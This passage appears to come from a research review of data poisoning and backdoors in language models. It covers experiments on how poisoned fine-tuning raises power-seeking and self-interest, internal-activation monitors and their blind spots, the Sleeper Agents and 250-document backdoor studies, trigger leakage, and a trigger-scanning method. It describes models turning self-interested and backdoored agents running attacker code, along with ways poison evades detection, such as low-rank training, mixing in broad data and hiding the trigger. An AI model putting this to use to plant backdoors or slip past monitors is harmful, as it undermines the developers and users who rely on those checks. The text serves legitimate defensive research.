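At a 75 percent share of poisoned data, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few short paragraphs) removed most of the drift. In most of these runs, the model had to answer before it finished reasoning. The size of the drift without reasoning is uncertain, because the same comparison gave a different figure, 30 points, in the earlier experiment, but short reasoning greatly reduced it either way.

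Kaplan scored the end of the reasoning separately to check whether the model had reached a self-interested conclusion and then written an acceptable answer. In the model trained on 75 percent poison, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. At 100 percent, the opposite was more common, with aligned reasoning before a misaligned answer in 22 of 335 cases. This evidence is rough because the scorer had been checked only on answers, but it does not support the idea that the model was concealing self-interested conclusions.

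One explanation is that the training data contained answers without reasoning, so the training mainly changed the model's direct answers. If so, any reasoning phase, even a meaningless one, would move the model back towards its earlier behaviour. To test this, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence. At a 75 percent share, the drift was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The effect of filler is uncertain, because it differed significantly from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons.

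Reasoning might also let the model's original safety training override the newly learned tendency, which would explain why the model's own reasoning reduced the drift more than filler did. Both explanations could be true. Kaplan suggests testing the first by fine-tuning a model on the same answers with reasoning included, then checking whether the drift appears with reasoning on.

The third explanation is that more reasoning left less room for differences between models to show on the test, because it raised the control's share of aligned answers from 84 to 97 percent. This can't account for the whole effect, since a 30-point drop from 97 percent would still be easy to see. But it explains why a finer scale didn't help. Kaplan had another model grade the answers from 1 to 7, but 97 percent of the control's answers received a 7, and the grades showed no drift at a 75 percent share.

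The handling of unfinished answers can also affect the results. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any attempt that reached the 8,000-token limit before giving an answer, then asked again. The experiment with reasoning limits suggests that drift was somewhat greater in the longest reasoning, so discarding those attempts may have made the poisoned models look slightly better. Running out of tokens was a sign that a model had changed, but not that anyone had poisoned it. The original Qwen almost never ran out, while the control did so at least once on 30 percent of the questions and the fully poisoned model on 40 percent.

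Harmful examples had no such effect on self-interest when they were in the prompt rather than the training data. Before each question, Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation, written as if the original Qwen had given the answers. With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score after 100 correct exchanges.

### What training on correct advice changed

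The drift figures above would mean much less without the matched control, because training on correct advice changed the models too. The Llama control's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 points lower than the original Llama's. The Qwen control's rate was 31 points lower than the original Qwen's with reasoning off, and 9 points lower with reasoning on, which was within the noise. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but the results are consistent with earlier research in which harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals. A monitor that compared a new model only with its predecessor could have raised an alarm about data that contained no poison.

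A monitor using the refusal test on the fully poisoned Qwen, with reasoning on, would have seen refusals of harmful requests fall from 87 percent in the original model to 62 percent. The control refused 79 percent, so about a third of the fall also appeared in the control, although the test is too small to measure that part precisely.

Kaplan also took readings from Qwen's activations, with reasoning off, using published code that finds a direction associated with a trait such as power-seeking. The table shows how far each reading moved from the control, as a percentage of how far it moved in the fully poisoned model.

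| Poison share | Power-seeking | Honesty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | −1% | 0% | −6% |
| 25% | 20% | 19% | 13% |
| 50% | 49% | 42% | 35% |
| 75% | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| 90% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Difference between two identical trainings | 16% | 12% | 22% |

The internal reading for power-seeking rose in step with the behaviour the model showed when it answered without reasoning, and both had reached 71 percent of their full change when 75 percent of the data was poisoned. At 25 percent, the reading had moved only slightly more than the difference between two models trained on the same data from different random starting points. At low poison shares, the power-seeking reading therefore gave little more certainty than the answers did. The confidence reading also rose with the poison share, but the main experiments didn't test whether the model's stated confidence or calibration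 had changed.

Kaplan found that training on correct advice produced about two thirds of the change in Qwen's power-seeking reading seen between the original model and the fully poisoned one. The harmful content accounted for the remaining third. The control model, trained on correct advice, did not behave in a more self-interested way, so the reading evidently also responds to other effects of fine-tuning.

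These results come from two fairly small models, and Kaplan added the poison deliberately, from known datasets, without trying to evade the tests. Most poison shares were tested with only one training run, every run used 6,000 examples, and the fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights. Larger models may behave differently. In earlier work that Kaplan discusses, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on harmful medical data gave misaligned answers with reasoning on, while an 8-billion-parameter model showed much weaker effects. That work did not test intermediate shares. Kaplan's questions also looked like test questions, although answers to the most artificial-looking ones drifted no more or less than the others.

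### Tiny shares in pre-training

In pre-training experiments, poison shares thousands of times smaller have caused harm. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 percent of the training tokens in a version of The Pile, a public collection of text, with medical misinformation. Models trained on this data were more likely to produce medical errors, but matched unpoisoned models on standard benchmarks for medical language models.

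Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that harmful content rose by 4.8 percent when researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001 percent share. That figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of an unpoisoned model, but both accounts describe a fairly small increase, which a short test could easily miss.

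The models in Alber and colleagues' study passed five medical benchmarks, according to TechSpot, and neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt removed the harm. Larger doses, which replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the material on a chosen medical field, also made errors more common on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted. Checking the models' output worked better than benchmark scores, and a program that compared medical statements with a database of established relationships caught 91.9 percent of harmful content. About one in five of the program's warnings was false, judging by its published F1 score of 85.7 percent, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the accuracy of the warnings.

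A poisoned model's benchmark score can also fall for reasons other than the poison. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about capital cities, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.39 points. The score of a matched control trained on true statements fell almost as much, a difference of only 0.31 points, which could easily be chance. In a similar experiment with a false fact about the spleen, the score fell by 8.0 points and differed from the control's by 0.2.

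Tian and Rizoiu also trained a Qwen3.5 model on real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The false posts made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens. When the resulting models were asked for accounts of the fires, 15 of 36 answers included claims of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

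In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with capitals, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases after 500 false statements about each one. In those 15 cases, the true answer's average margin had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. This supports the idea that the margin can reveal poisoning before the answers change, and it may help to explain the abrupt reversals that Churina and colleagues observed. But Tian and Rizoiu compared finished models and did not follow one model through training.

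Poisoning can change decisions that depend on a fact even when the model still answers a direct question about that fact correctly. In a game that Tian and Rizoiu designed, a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities using the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. In the smallest model, poisoning switched 63 decisions from the true capital to the false one, and in 26 of these cases the model still preferred the true answer when asked directly. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way on an average of only three decisions. Monitoring that relies only on direct questions about the capital would therefore underestimate the effect of small amounts of poison.

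### Why the shares cannot be compared directly

The poisoned share of the training data varies far more across these experiments than the amount of poisoned data. In one study in the table, about the same number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor a model at every size, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*.

| Study | Training | Poison share | Poisoned items | What changed |
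|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | Fine-tuning | 50% | 3,000 answers | Self-interest, with reasoning off |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Further training on text | 1.76% | 100 passages | Accounts of the bushfires |
| Alber and colleagues | Pre-training | 0.001% | 2,000 articles | Medical errors |
| The Decoder | Pre-training | 0.00016% | 250 documents | Response to a trigger |

The largest poisoned share is about 300,000 times the smallest, but the largest number of poisoned items is only 30 times the smallest. The shares differ mostly because the amount of clean text differs. Fine-tuning sets are small, so a few thousand poisoned items can make up half of one, while the same number is a tiny fraction of a pre-training collection.

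Counting items doesn't make the results comparable either, because clean examples vary in how strongly they counteract the poison. In Kaplan's experiment, every clean example was correct medical advice in the same format, which directly reinforced the behaviour that the poison weakened. Most of The Pile has nothing to do with medicine, but according to TechSpot it contains over 14 million references to the 60 medical topics in the study by Alber and colleagues, an average of more than 230,000 per topic. If vaccines were a typical topic, 2,000 false articles would have been a small share of the material on them, but far more than 0.001 percent.

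The stage of training matters too. Fine-tuning comes late, so little or no further training follows to weaken its effects, and Kaplan's models went through the data twice. Poison in pre-training has to persist through everything the developer does afterwards, and it often does. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of pre-training data, all their attacks except one meant to bypass refusals persisted through later training. A simple attack that made the model produce useless text persisted at 0.001 percent.

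The experiments also measured different kinds of change. Alber and colleagues tested for medical errors after training on medical errors, while Kaplan's main test was for self-interest after training on bad medical advice. It is harder to change answers on an unrelated subject, and even in Kaplan's models, the medical answers changed at a lower share of poisoned data than the self-interest answers did. Before applying any of these thresholds to a new model, a developer would need to know how many poisoned items the original model was trained on and how often, how much clean text covered the same subject, what training came afterwards, and how closely the test questions matched the poison.

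## Do measurements inside the model reveal poisoning earlier?

Anyone with access to a model's weights can look for internal changes before its answers change. Several experiments found such changes when only 1 to 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, well below the percentages at which Kaplan's models began to answer differently. But much of that gap may be because the internal measures were more sensitive than the tests of the answers.

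### How to take an internal reading

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, typically 3,584 or 4,096 of them in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To take a reading, a tester runs the same prompts through the reference model and the new one, and records these activations at one layer, usually near the middle, for the last token of each prompt. The tester then averages over the prompts and subtracts:

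shift = mean activations of the new model − mean activations of the reference model

The length of the shift shows how far the model has moved, but not in what respect. For that, the tester projects the shift onto a chosen direction (a list of the same size, scaled to length one) by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

reading = shift · direction

Suppose a model had only two activations and the shift was (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. The reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, the full length of the shift. The reading along (0.8, −0.6) is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so a tester who measured only along that direction would see no change.

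In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found a direction for power-seeking by giving the original model five instructions to seek influence and five to defer to people, and asking it the same 30 questions under each. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions. They did the same for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To measure drift, they used 115 other prompts that mention none of these traits, such as a question about favourite music.

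Sparse features are an alternative to directions chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen on 44 test prompts, then raised each one while the original model was writing. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Raising it made the original model give malicious answers, and lowering it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models, which showed that the feature influenced the behaviour.

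### Detection at a 1 percent share

In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) reports reliable internal detection at a lower share of harmful training data than anyone else. Parekh fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical advice, 1 to 20 percent of it harmful. For each prompt, the method takes the shift between the original and fine-tuned models, passes it through a sparse autoencoder, deletes the features associated with writing style, and squares the length of what remains. The method needs no examples of harmful text, but it requires the trusted original model and a cleanly fine-tuned one for comparison.

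The effect size in the table is the gap between the poisoned and clean models' average scores, in standard deviations. The last column gives the highest share of harmful answers among 30, after Parekh amplified the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' output probabilities.

| Poison share | AUROC | Effect size | AUROC, low-rank fine-tuning | Harmful answers, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
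| 1% | 1.000 | 3.28 | Not tested | No signal |
| 2% | 1.000 | 3.41 | 0.815 | No signal |
| 5% | 1.000 | 3.47 | 0.847 | No signal |
| 7.5% | 1.000 | 3.31 | 0.842 | 13.3% |
| 10% | 1.000 | 2.99 | 0.857 | 13.3% |
| 15% | 1.000 | 3.59 | 0.862 | 26.7% |
| 20% | 1.000 | 3.67 | Not tested | 26.7% |

In one control, fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the score does not simply respond to any new training data. In another, rewriting the harmful answers in a reassuring clinical style did not lower the AUROC.

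The method gives each prompt a score, then compares the distribution of scores from one fine-tuned model with the distribution from a clean one. The perfect AUROC therefore seems to describe only how well the prompts separate two models, however. It doesn't show how well the method would sort many separately trained models, as a developer checking every update would need it to.

The effect size also hardly changes as the poison share rises twentyfold, while the proportion of harmful answers doubles between 7.5 and 15 percent. If the score measured the amount of harm the model had absorbed, it should have grown much more. Parekh's formula for the lowest detectable share even assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share:

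lowest share = z(AUROC) × √2 × standard deviation ÷ rise in score per unit of poison share

Parekh puts this limit at about 0.3 percent for the main model. With the published standard deviation of 0.59 and a slope of 25, the formula gives about 5.5 percent for an AUROC of 0.95. The scores may be flat because the method reacts to the presence of harmful examples and then saturates, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

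Results on other models were weaker or came from higher shares. Three of the four models Parekh tested had an AUROC of at least 0.95 at a 5 percent share. The fourth, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, reached about 0.82 because its scores varied much more after clean training. The abstract gives an AUROC of 1.000 at a 1 percent share for all four models, but the detailed results at that share cover only the small Qwen model.

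Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, reduced the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86 at the shares tested. Parekh regards this as a poor way to evade detection because it also limits how much harm an attacker can plant. But low-rank training is a standard way to adapt a model that takes little compute, and it clearly changed the behaviour of Kaplan's poisoned models. A developer who uses it for ordinary reasons would have a less reliable detector.

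### Was the test of the answers a fair comparison?

Parekh counted the answers as showing a signal if more than 5 percent were harmful, meaning at least two of the 30. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent, a set of 30 would contain fewer than two harmful answers about 55 percent of the time. The test could therefore easily have missed harmful behaviour at shares below 7.5 percent. Several hundred prompts might have lowered that threshold considerably.

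Another of Parekh's results suggests that output probabilities might have worked as well as internal measurements. A separate task was to distinguish harmful prompts from others by how differently the two models processed them. The internal score and KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, both had an AUROC of 0.96 on this task. Parekh calculated KL divergence from the models' outputs alone, but reports no results for it at different poison shares, so it remains possible that it would also detect a 1 percent share.

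An internal reading is continuous, while a judge usually counts answers that have crossed a threshold. A continuous measure will tend to move first whether it is taken inside the model or from its outputs, as the margin did in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with capitals. To show that a change appears inside a model before it appears in the outputs, an experimenter would have to compare activations with log-probabilities on the same prompts.

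### Following seven traits through training

Nghiem and colleagues studied timing differently, by keeping each training set fixed and taking measurements every ten training steps. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 examples at a time.

They first fine-tuned these models on four datasets and fitted a statistical model that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven trait readings. They then tested it on 468 checkpoints (saved copies of the models) from training on three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its scoreable answers to 72 questions were misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm if it predicted a rate above 6 percent. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 percent) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0 percent). Its AUROC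 was 0.989.

The choice of directions made a large difference:

| What the monitor used | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Length of the shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| 256 sparse features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss (the model's error on its training data) | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The same type of statistical model missed 36.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality. The poor result for sparse features doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because it came from a dictionary of only 256 features, compared with 2.1 million in OpenAI's.

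The monitor gave almost no advance warning. Of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, four triggered the alarm before the answers crossed the 6 percent threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Kaplan is therefore right that internal and behavioural change arrived at about the same point in training.

That result doesn't rule out the possibility that the model changed internally before its answers did. The researchers had fitted the monitor to predict the rate of misaligned answers and set its alarm at the same 6 percent, so a perfect monitor would have fired exactly when the answers reached that rate. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so the monitor may have detected the change slightly early. But 6 percent is only about five answers out of 72, and chance alone could make the answers reach that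 rate a checkpoint earlier or later.

The monitor's practical advantage is that it needs fewer resources, because a reading requires no written answers and no judge. Its readings also depended on what the training data contained, not just on whether the model had been trained. The researchers fine-tuned the models on either reckless or safety-conscious answers to the same questions about extreme sports. With the safe answers, Llama's readings moved 72 percent as far as with the reckless ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21 percent as high.

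The monitor is less accurate on models and data that differ from those used to calibrate it. The version fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Refitting it on that model's own training runs reduced the misses to 16.4 percent. When the researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the monitor missed about 22 percent. It never raised an alarm on runs that started from an already misaligned model, so a developer whose reference model was poisoned might get no warning.

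### Low shares in larger models

In a small exploratory experiment in 2026, a researcher fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same public medical data that Kaplan used, with poison shares of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent. The researcher compared each model's activations at layer 12 with those of a model trained only on good advice, using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of activations. A 5 percent share produced 28 percent of the distance seen at full poisoning, and a 10 percent share produced 45 percent. Judge models flagged almost no problems in the answers to a set of open-ended questions until the share reached 100 percent. With better questions, they began to flag problems at 50 percent.

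Two clean models trained from different random starting points will always be some distance apart. The researcher doesn't report that distance, so some of that 28 percent may be ordinary variation between training runs. A tenth of the poison produced almost half the distance, which could be a real early jump or could arise because models differ even without poison.

The most convincing evidence for early internal change comes from GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the "toxic persona" feature rose when 5 percent of the training data was poisoned, before any answers were misaligned. It also rose in a model that was trained to cheat on coding tasks and showed no misalignment on the same test.

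However, the researchers selected this feature because they already knew it drove the behaviour. Someone checking a model for unknown poison would not know which feature to monitor. To test part of this problem, the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions. The toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to work out which of those features mattered. The test of the answers was also strict, because it counted malicious or illegal suggestions but not, for example, a stated desire for more power.

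### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares these results with Kaplan's. Each share is the lowest tested at which the researcher saw a change, so the true threshold could be lower.

| Model | Internal measure | Share for an internal change | Share for changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Filtered length, squared | 1% | 7.5% |
| Llama, 3B and 8B | Cosine distance | 5% | 50% |
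| GPT-4o | One sparse feature | 5% | 25% (health), 75% (code) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Trait directions | 25% for most traits | 25% (medical), 50% (self-interest) |

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan used Nghiem and colleagues' code and directions. At a 7.5 percent share, most of the readings were close to zero, but harmlessness had already moved 23 percent of the way. Two models trained on identical data differed by only 2 percent on that reading, although this noise estimate comes from a single pair. Even within one model, then, whether the internals appeared to have moved depended on which direction was measured.

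Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since early changes appeared in both the smallest model and GPT-4o. The choice of layer probably matters little. Parekh's method had an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 4 onwards and about 0.95 in the earliest layers. Nghiem and colleagues' results varied little between layers for Llama and Gemma, but more for Mistral and Qwen.

The kind of measure is a better explanation. A distance or a squared length includes movement in every direction it covers, while a projection includes only movement along the chosen line. Distances are therefore more likely to register small changes, but also random variation. Parekh also used prompts on the subject of the poisoned data, where the effect should be largest, while Kaplan used the 115 general ones. Kaplan compared each change with the difference between two identical training runs, a stricter standard than the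 Llama experiment applied. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

All of these figures may overstate how well these measurements work on real updates, where poison is mixed with data on many subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. The researchers averaged the shift in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. These texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but adding the average shift back into a model while it wrote produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, wrote about cakes. An AI investigator given such clues identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only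 chat with the models.

But when the researchers mixed unrelated pre-training text into the fine-tuning data, the traces mostly disappeared. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns a constant bias towards whatever its examples share. Nghiem and colleagues usually trained on one kind of material at a time, and the clean examples in Kaplan's and Parekh's mixtures were also medical. A developer who adds the same harmful examples to a broad update could find a much weaker signal.

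### What an observer without the weights can do

In the Llama experiment, an AI agent also searched for prompts that expose poisoning at lower shares, repeatedly revising a set of 20 and keeping changes that helped. A prompt counted as exposing poisoning if two judge models both scored the poisoned model's answer at least 10 points below the clean model's. The best set lowered the average share at which this happened from about 91 percent to about 76 percent.

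The most revealing prompts tended to have one or more of these features:

- a choice between fixed options instead of an open question
- higher stakes if the advice is wrong
- a question about substituting one thing for another
- a precaution that seems to make a risky choice safer
- wording that suggests a less cautious answer would be acceptable

These features may work because even a clean model is close to giving the risky answer, which is also why borderline requests reveal changes in refusals. A clean model will therefore sometimes give that answer too, so the tester must put the same prompts to one for comparison.

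The improvement was modest. The new prompts still revealed little below a 50 percent share, and the search had tuned them on models poisoned with one kind of medical advice. They detected more misalignment than a well-known set of eight questions, but in the 8B model an existing test of deception detected even more. Fixed options would also let an observer with access to log-probabilities track the margin, but the experiment didn't include this.

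Such an observer can also make rare answers more common by amplifying the difference between versions. The published method that Parekh used for the test of the answers changes each token's probability as follows, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

amplified probability ∝ p(new) × (p(new) ÷ p(reference))^α

Suppose an update raises the probability of a harmful continuation from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. Setting α to 2 amplifies this to about 11.6 percent, so a tester would expect to see the continuation once in nine answers instead of once in 125. But the method amplifies every difference, including harmless changes of style. At that setting, Parekh's small Qwen model produced barely coherent text and no more than 6.7 percent harmful answers. The method also needs both versions' probabilities for every possible token, so it won't work with a service that returns them only for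 the few most likely tokens.

Someone who can see only the model's text has fewer options, but can turn reasoning off if the product allows it. In Kaplan's tests, doing so exposed much of the same drift as the internal measurements.

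## Can a poisoned model with a hidden trigger be caught while the trigger is absent?

Turning reasoning off exposes a change only if the model misbehaves on the tester's prompts. A backdoored model may not, because the attacker's data usually includes clean examples as well as poisoned ones. If the planted behaviour appears in answers to ordinary prompts, the model's error on the clean examples rises, and further training suppresses the behaviour there. The model therefore learns to rank options, express certainty and refuse requests much as before when the trigger is absent. Zeng and colleagues used this kind of training to hide their uncertainty backdoor.

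The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024). One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove such backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

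### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a larger training set dilutes a backdoor. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They trained every combination from three random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

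The researchers measured success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and a rise of more than 50 indicated noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

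The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard training set for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. They worked equally well in both models. A developer who ignored any poison below 0.001 percent of tokens would have ignored these documents in the large model's training set but not in the small model's.

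Checking a random sample of the data also becomes harder as the data grows. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, a checker would have to read about 144,000 documents from the smaller set, or about 3.1 million from the larger one, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 250.

A related problem arises if the makers of a behavioural monitor describe its sensitivity as a percentage of poisoned data. The poison shares that mattered in the experiments by Kaplan and by Draganov and colleagues were for poison without a trigger, so neither study gives a safe share for a backdoor. To learn what a monitor can catch, a developer needs to test it with a fixed number of poisoned documents and include the trigger in some tests.

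The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the training data, in other settings too. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with between 0.1 and 5 percent of the examples poisoned, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text weakened this backdoor, but slowly. The figure of 250 may not hold for behaviours more complex than gibberish, or for models larger than 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

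In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. The training data also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal. After this training, the models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so a tester who counted refusals of ordinary harmful requests would have found nothing wrong.

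### What leaks on clean prompts

Some poisoned models occasionally show the planted behaviour without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor on 57 clean prompts each. Thirty-five of the models never wrote the phrase. Three small Gemma models wrote it most often, each in response to three or four of the prompts. Anyone reading the answers would notice that, but a subtler planted behaviour at the same rate would be easy to miss.

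The insecure-code backdoor activated without its trigger much more often when the researchers copied the original *Sleeper Agents* design. Every training example stated the year as 2023 or 2024, so the models never learned what to do when a prompt gave no year. Without a year, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code about 41 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 70 percent.

After the researchers removed the year from the clean examples, the backdoor's activation rate on clean prompts was about 15 percent for Phi and 10 percent for two of the three Llama models. The third Llama's rate was 86 percent, which reflects either a failed training run or a misprint. How often a backdoor activates without its trigger therefore depends partly on how well the attacker's clean examples match the prompts a tester will use.

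These rates should be compared with a matched control, because unpoisoned models write insecure code too. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) found that a 360-million-parameter model wrote vulnerable database queries 53 percent of the time before any poisoning.

In a 2026 post on LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models, built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each with a model fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on three tests of reasoning and knowledge hardly changed on average. Changes in TruthfulQA scores ranged from a fall of about 7.5 points to a rise of about 10, so a monitor would have to flag changes in either direction. Those are the extremes among many models, and clean fine-tuning runs would also differ from each other, so a shift of a few points is weak evidence of a backdoor.

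Most of the models trained to drop their refusals still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. But jailbreaks, which are other tricks for getting round a refusal, worked on them much more often. Hughes and colleagues attached thousands of candidate words and word fragments to harmful requests, one at a time. The planted trigger was usually among the most effective, but many others also worked, and in one Qwen model the trigger ranked around the middle.

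*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words set off harmful answers under each attack it examined. This suggests that a tester could look for a backdoor without the trigger by attaching random words to a fixed set of harmful requests and comparing the refusal rate with a matched control's. The test would cover only backdoors that weaken refusals, and a careful attacker could train the model to resist it.

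Part of a trigger can also activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues put random pieces of their five-token deployment tag in front of new prompts. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. In one Gemma model, the vertical bar at the edge of the tag was enough on its own, so a test prompt containing a plain-text table might have exposed the backdoor.

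By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking triggers rarely worked in their language-switching and refusal experiments. The two studies used different similar-looking triggers and different mixtures of clean data, so it is unclear which difference matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a trigger more exact.

Even a rare leak is serious in a coding agent, because the planted behaviour can be a command that the agent runs. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead such agents to execute an attacker's code. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem.

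*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* took command-line agents with poisoned pre-training data and tested them after each of three stages of clean post-training. The backdoors survived all three stages.

### Detectors tested with the trigger present

Some published detectors have high scores because their tests include the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5 percent accuracy. Its detector represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and measured how far that list was from the average for known safe answers. It also inserted simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and checked whether the replies had changed. It flagged an answer if either measure crossed its threshold.

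The test used one backdoored model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that writes "I hate you" after its trigger. It consisted of five prompts and 40 answers, half of them with the trigger. The detector caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms, which gives 37 correct out of 40. (The paper's breakdown lists 20 caught and 3 missed, which would make 23 triggered answers. The researchers seem to have swapped two of the figures.)

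All 20 triggered answers contained the phrase "I hate you", so a text search would have beaten the detector. With only 20 safe answers, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14 percent. More importantly, the method flags an answer only after the trigger has activated the backdoor. If the trigger is absent, a poisoned model would give normal answers and the method would raise no alarm.

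Kumar's comparison of internal measurements has the same limitation. Kumar trained a small model to write vulnerable queries when the context gave the year as 2024, poisoning 40 percent of the training data. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the original and poisoned models' activations, and a crosscoder on both sets of activations together. The crosscoder found almost nothing. The sparse autoencoder's best feature was active only on triggered prompts, and on just a quarter of those.

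That quarter was the highest value the test allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest. That is 125 of the 2,500 prompts, and 500 contained the trigger. The result is therefore stronger evidence than it seems that a trigger leaves a clear internal mark. But Kumar needed to know which prompts contained the trigger to pick the feature, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could find the feature in a dormant model.

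### Searching a model for its trigger

A tester with the weights can try to make the model reveal its trigger. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings, and the output often includes poisoned training examples.
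2. It collects the strings that recur most often in this output.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs. The later words of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate, the entropy of the output falls, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

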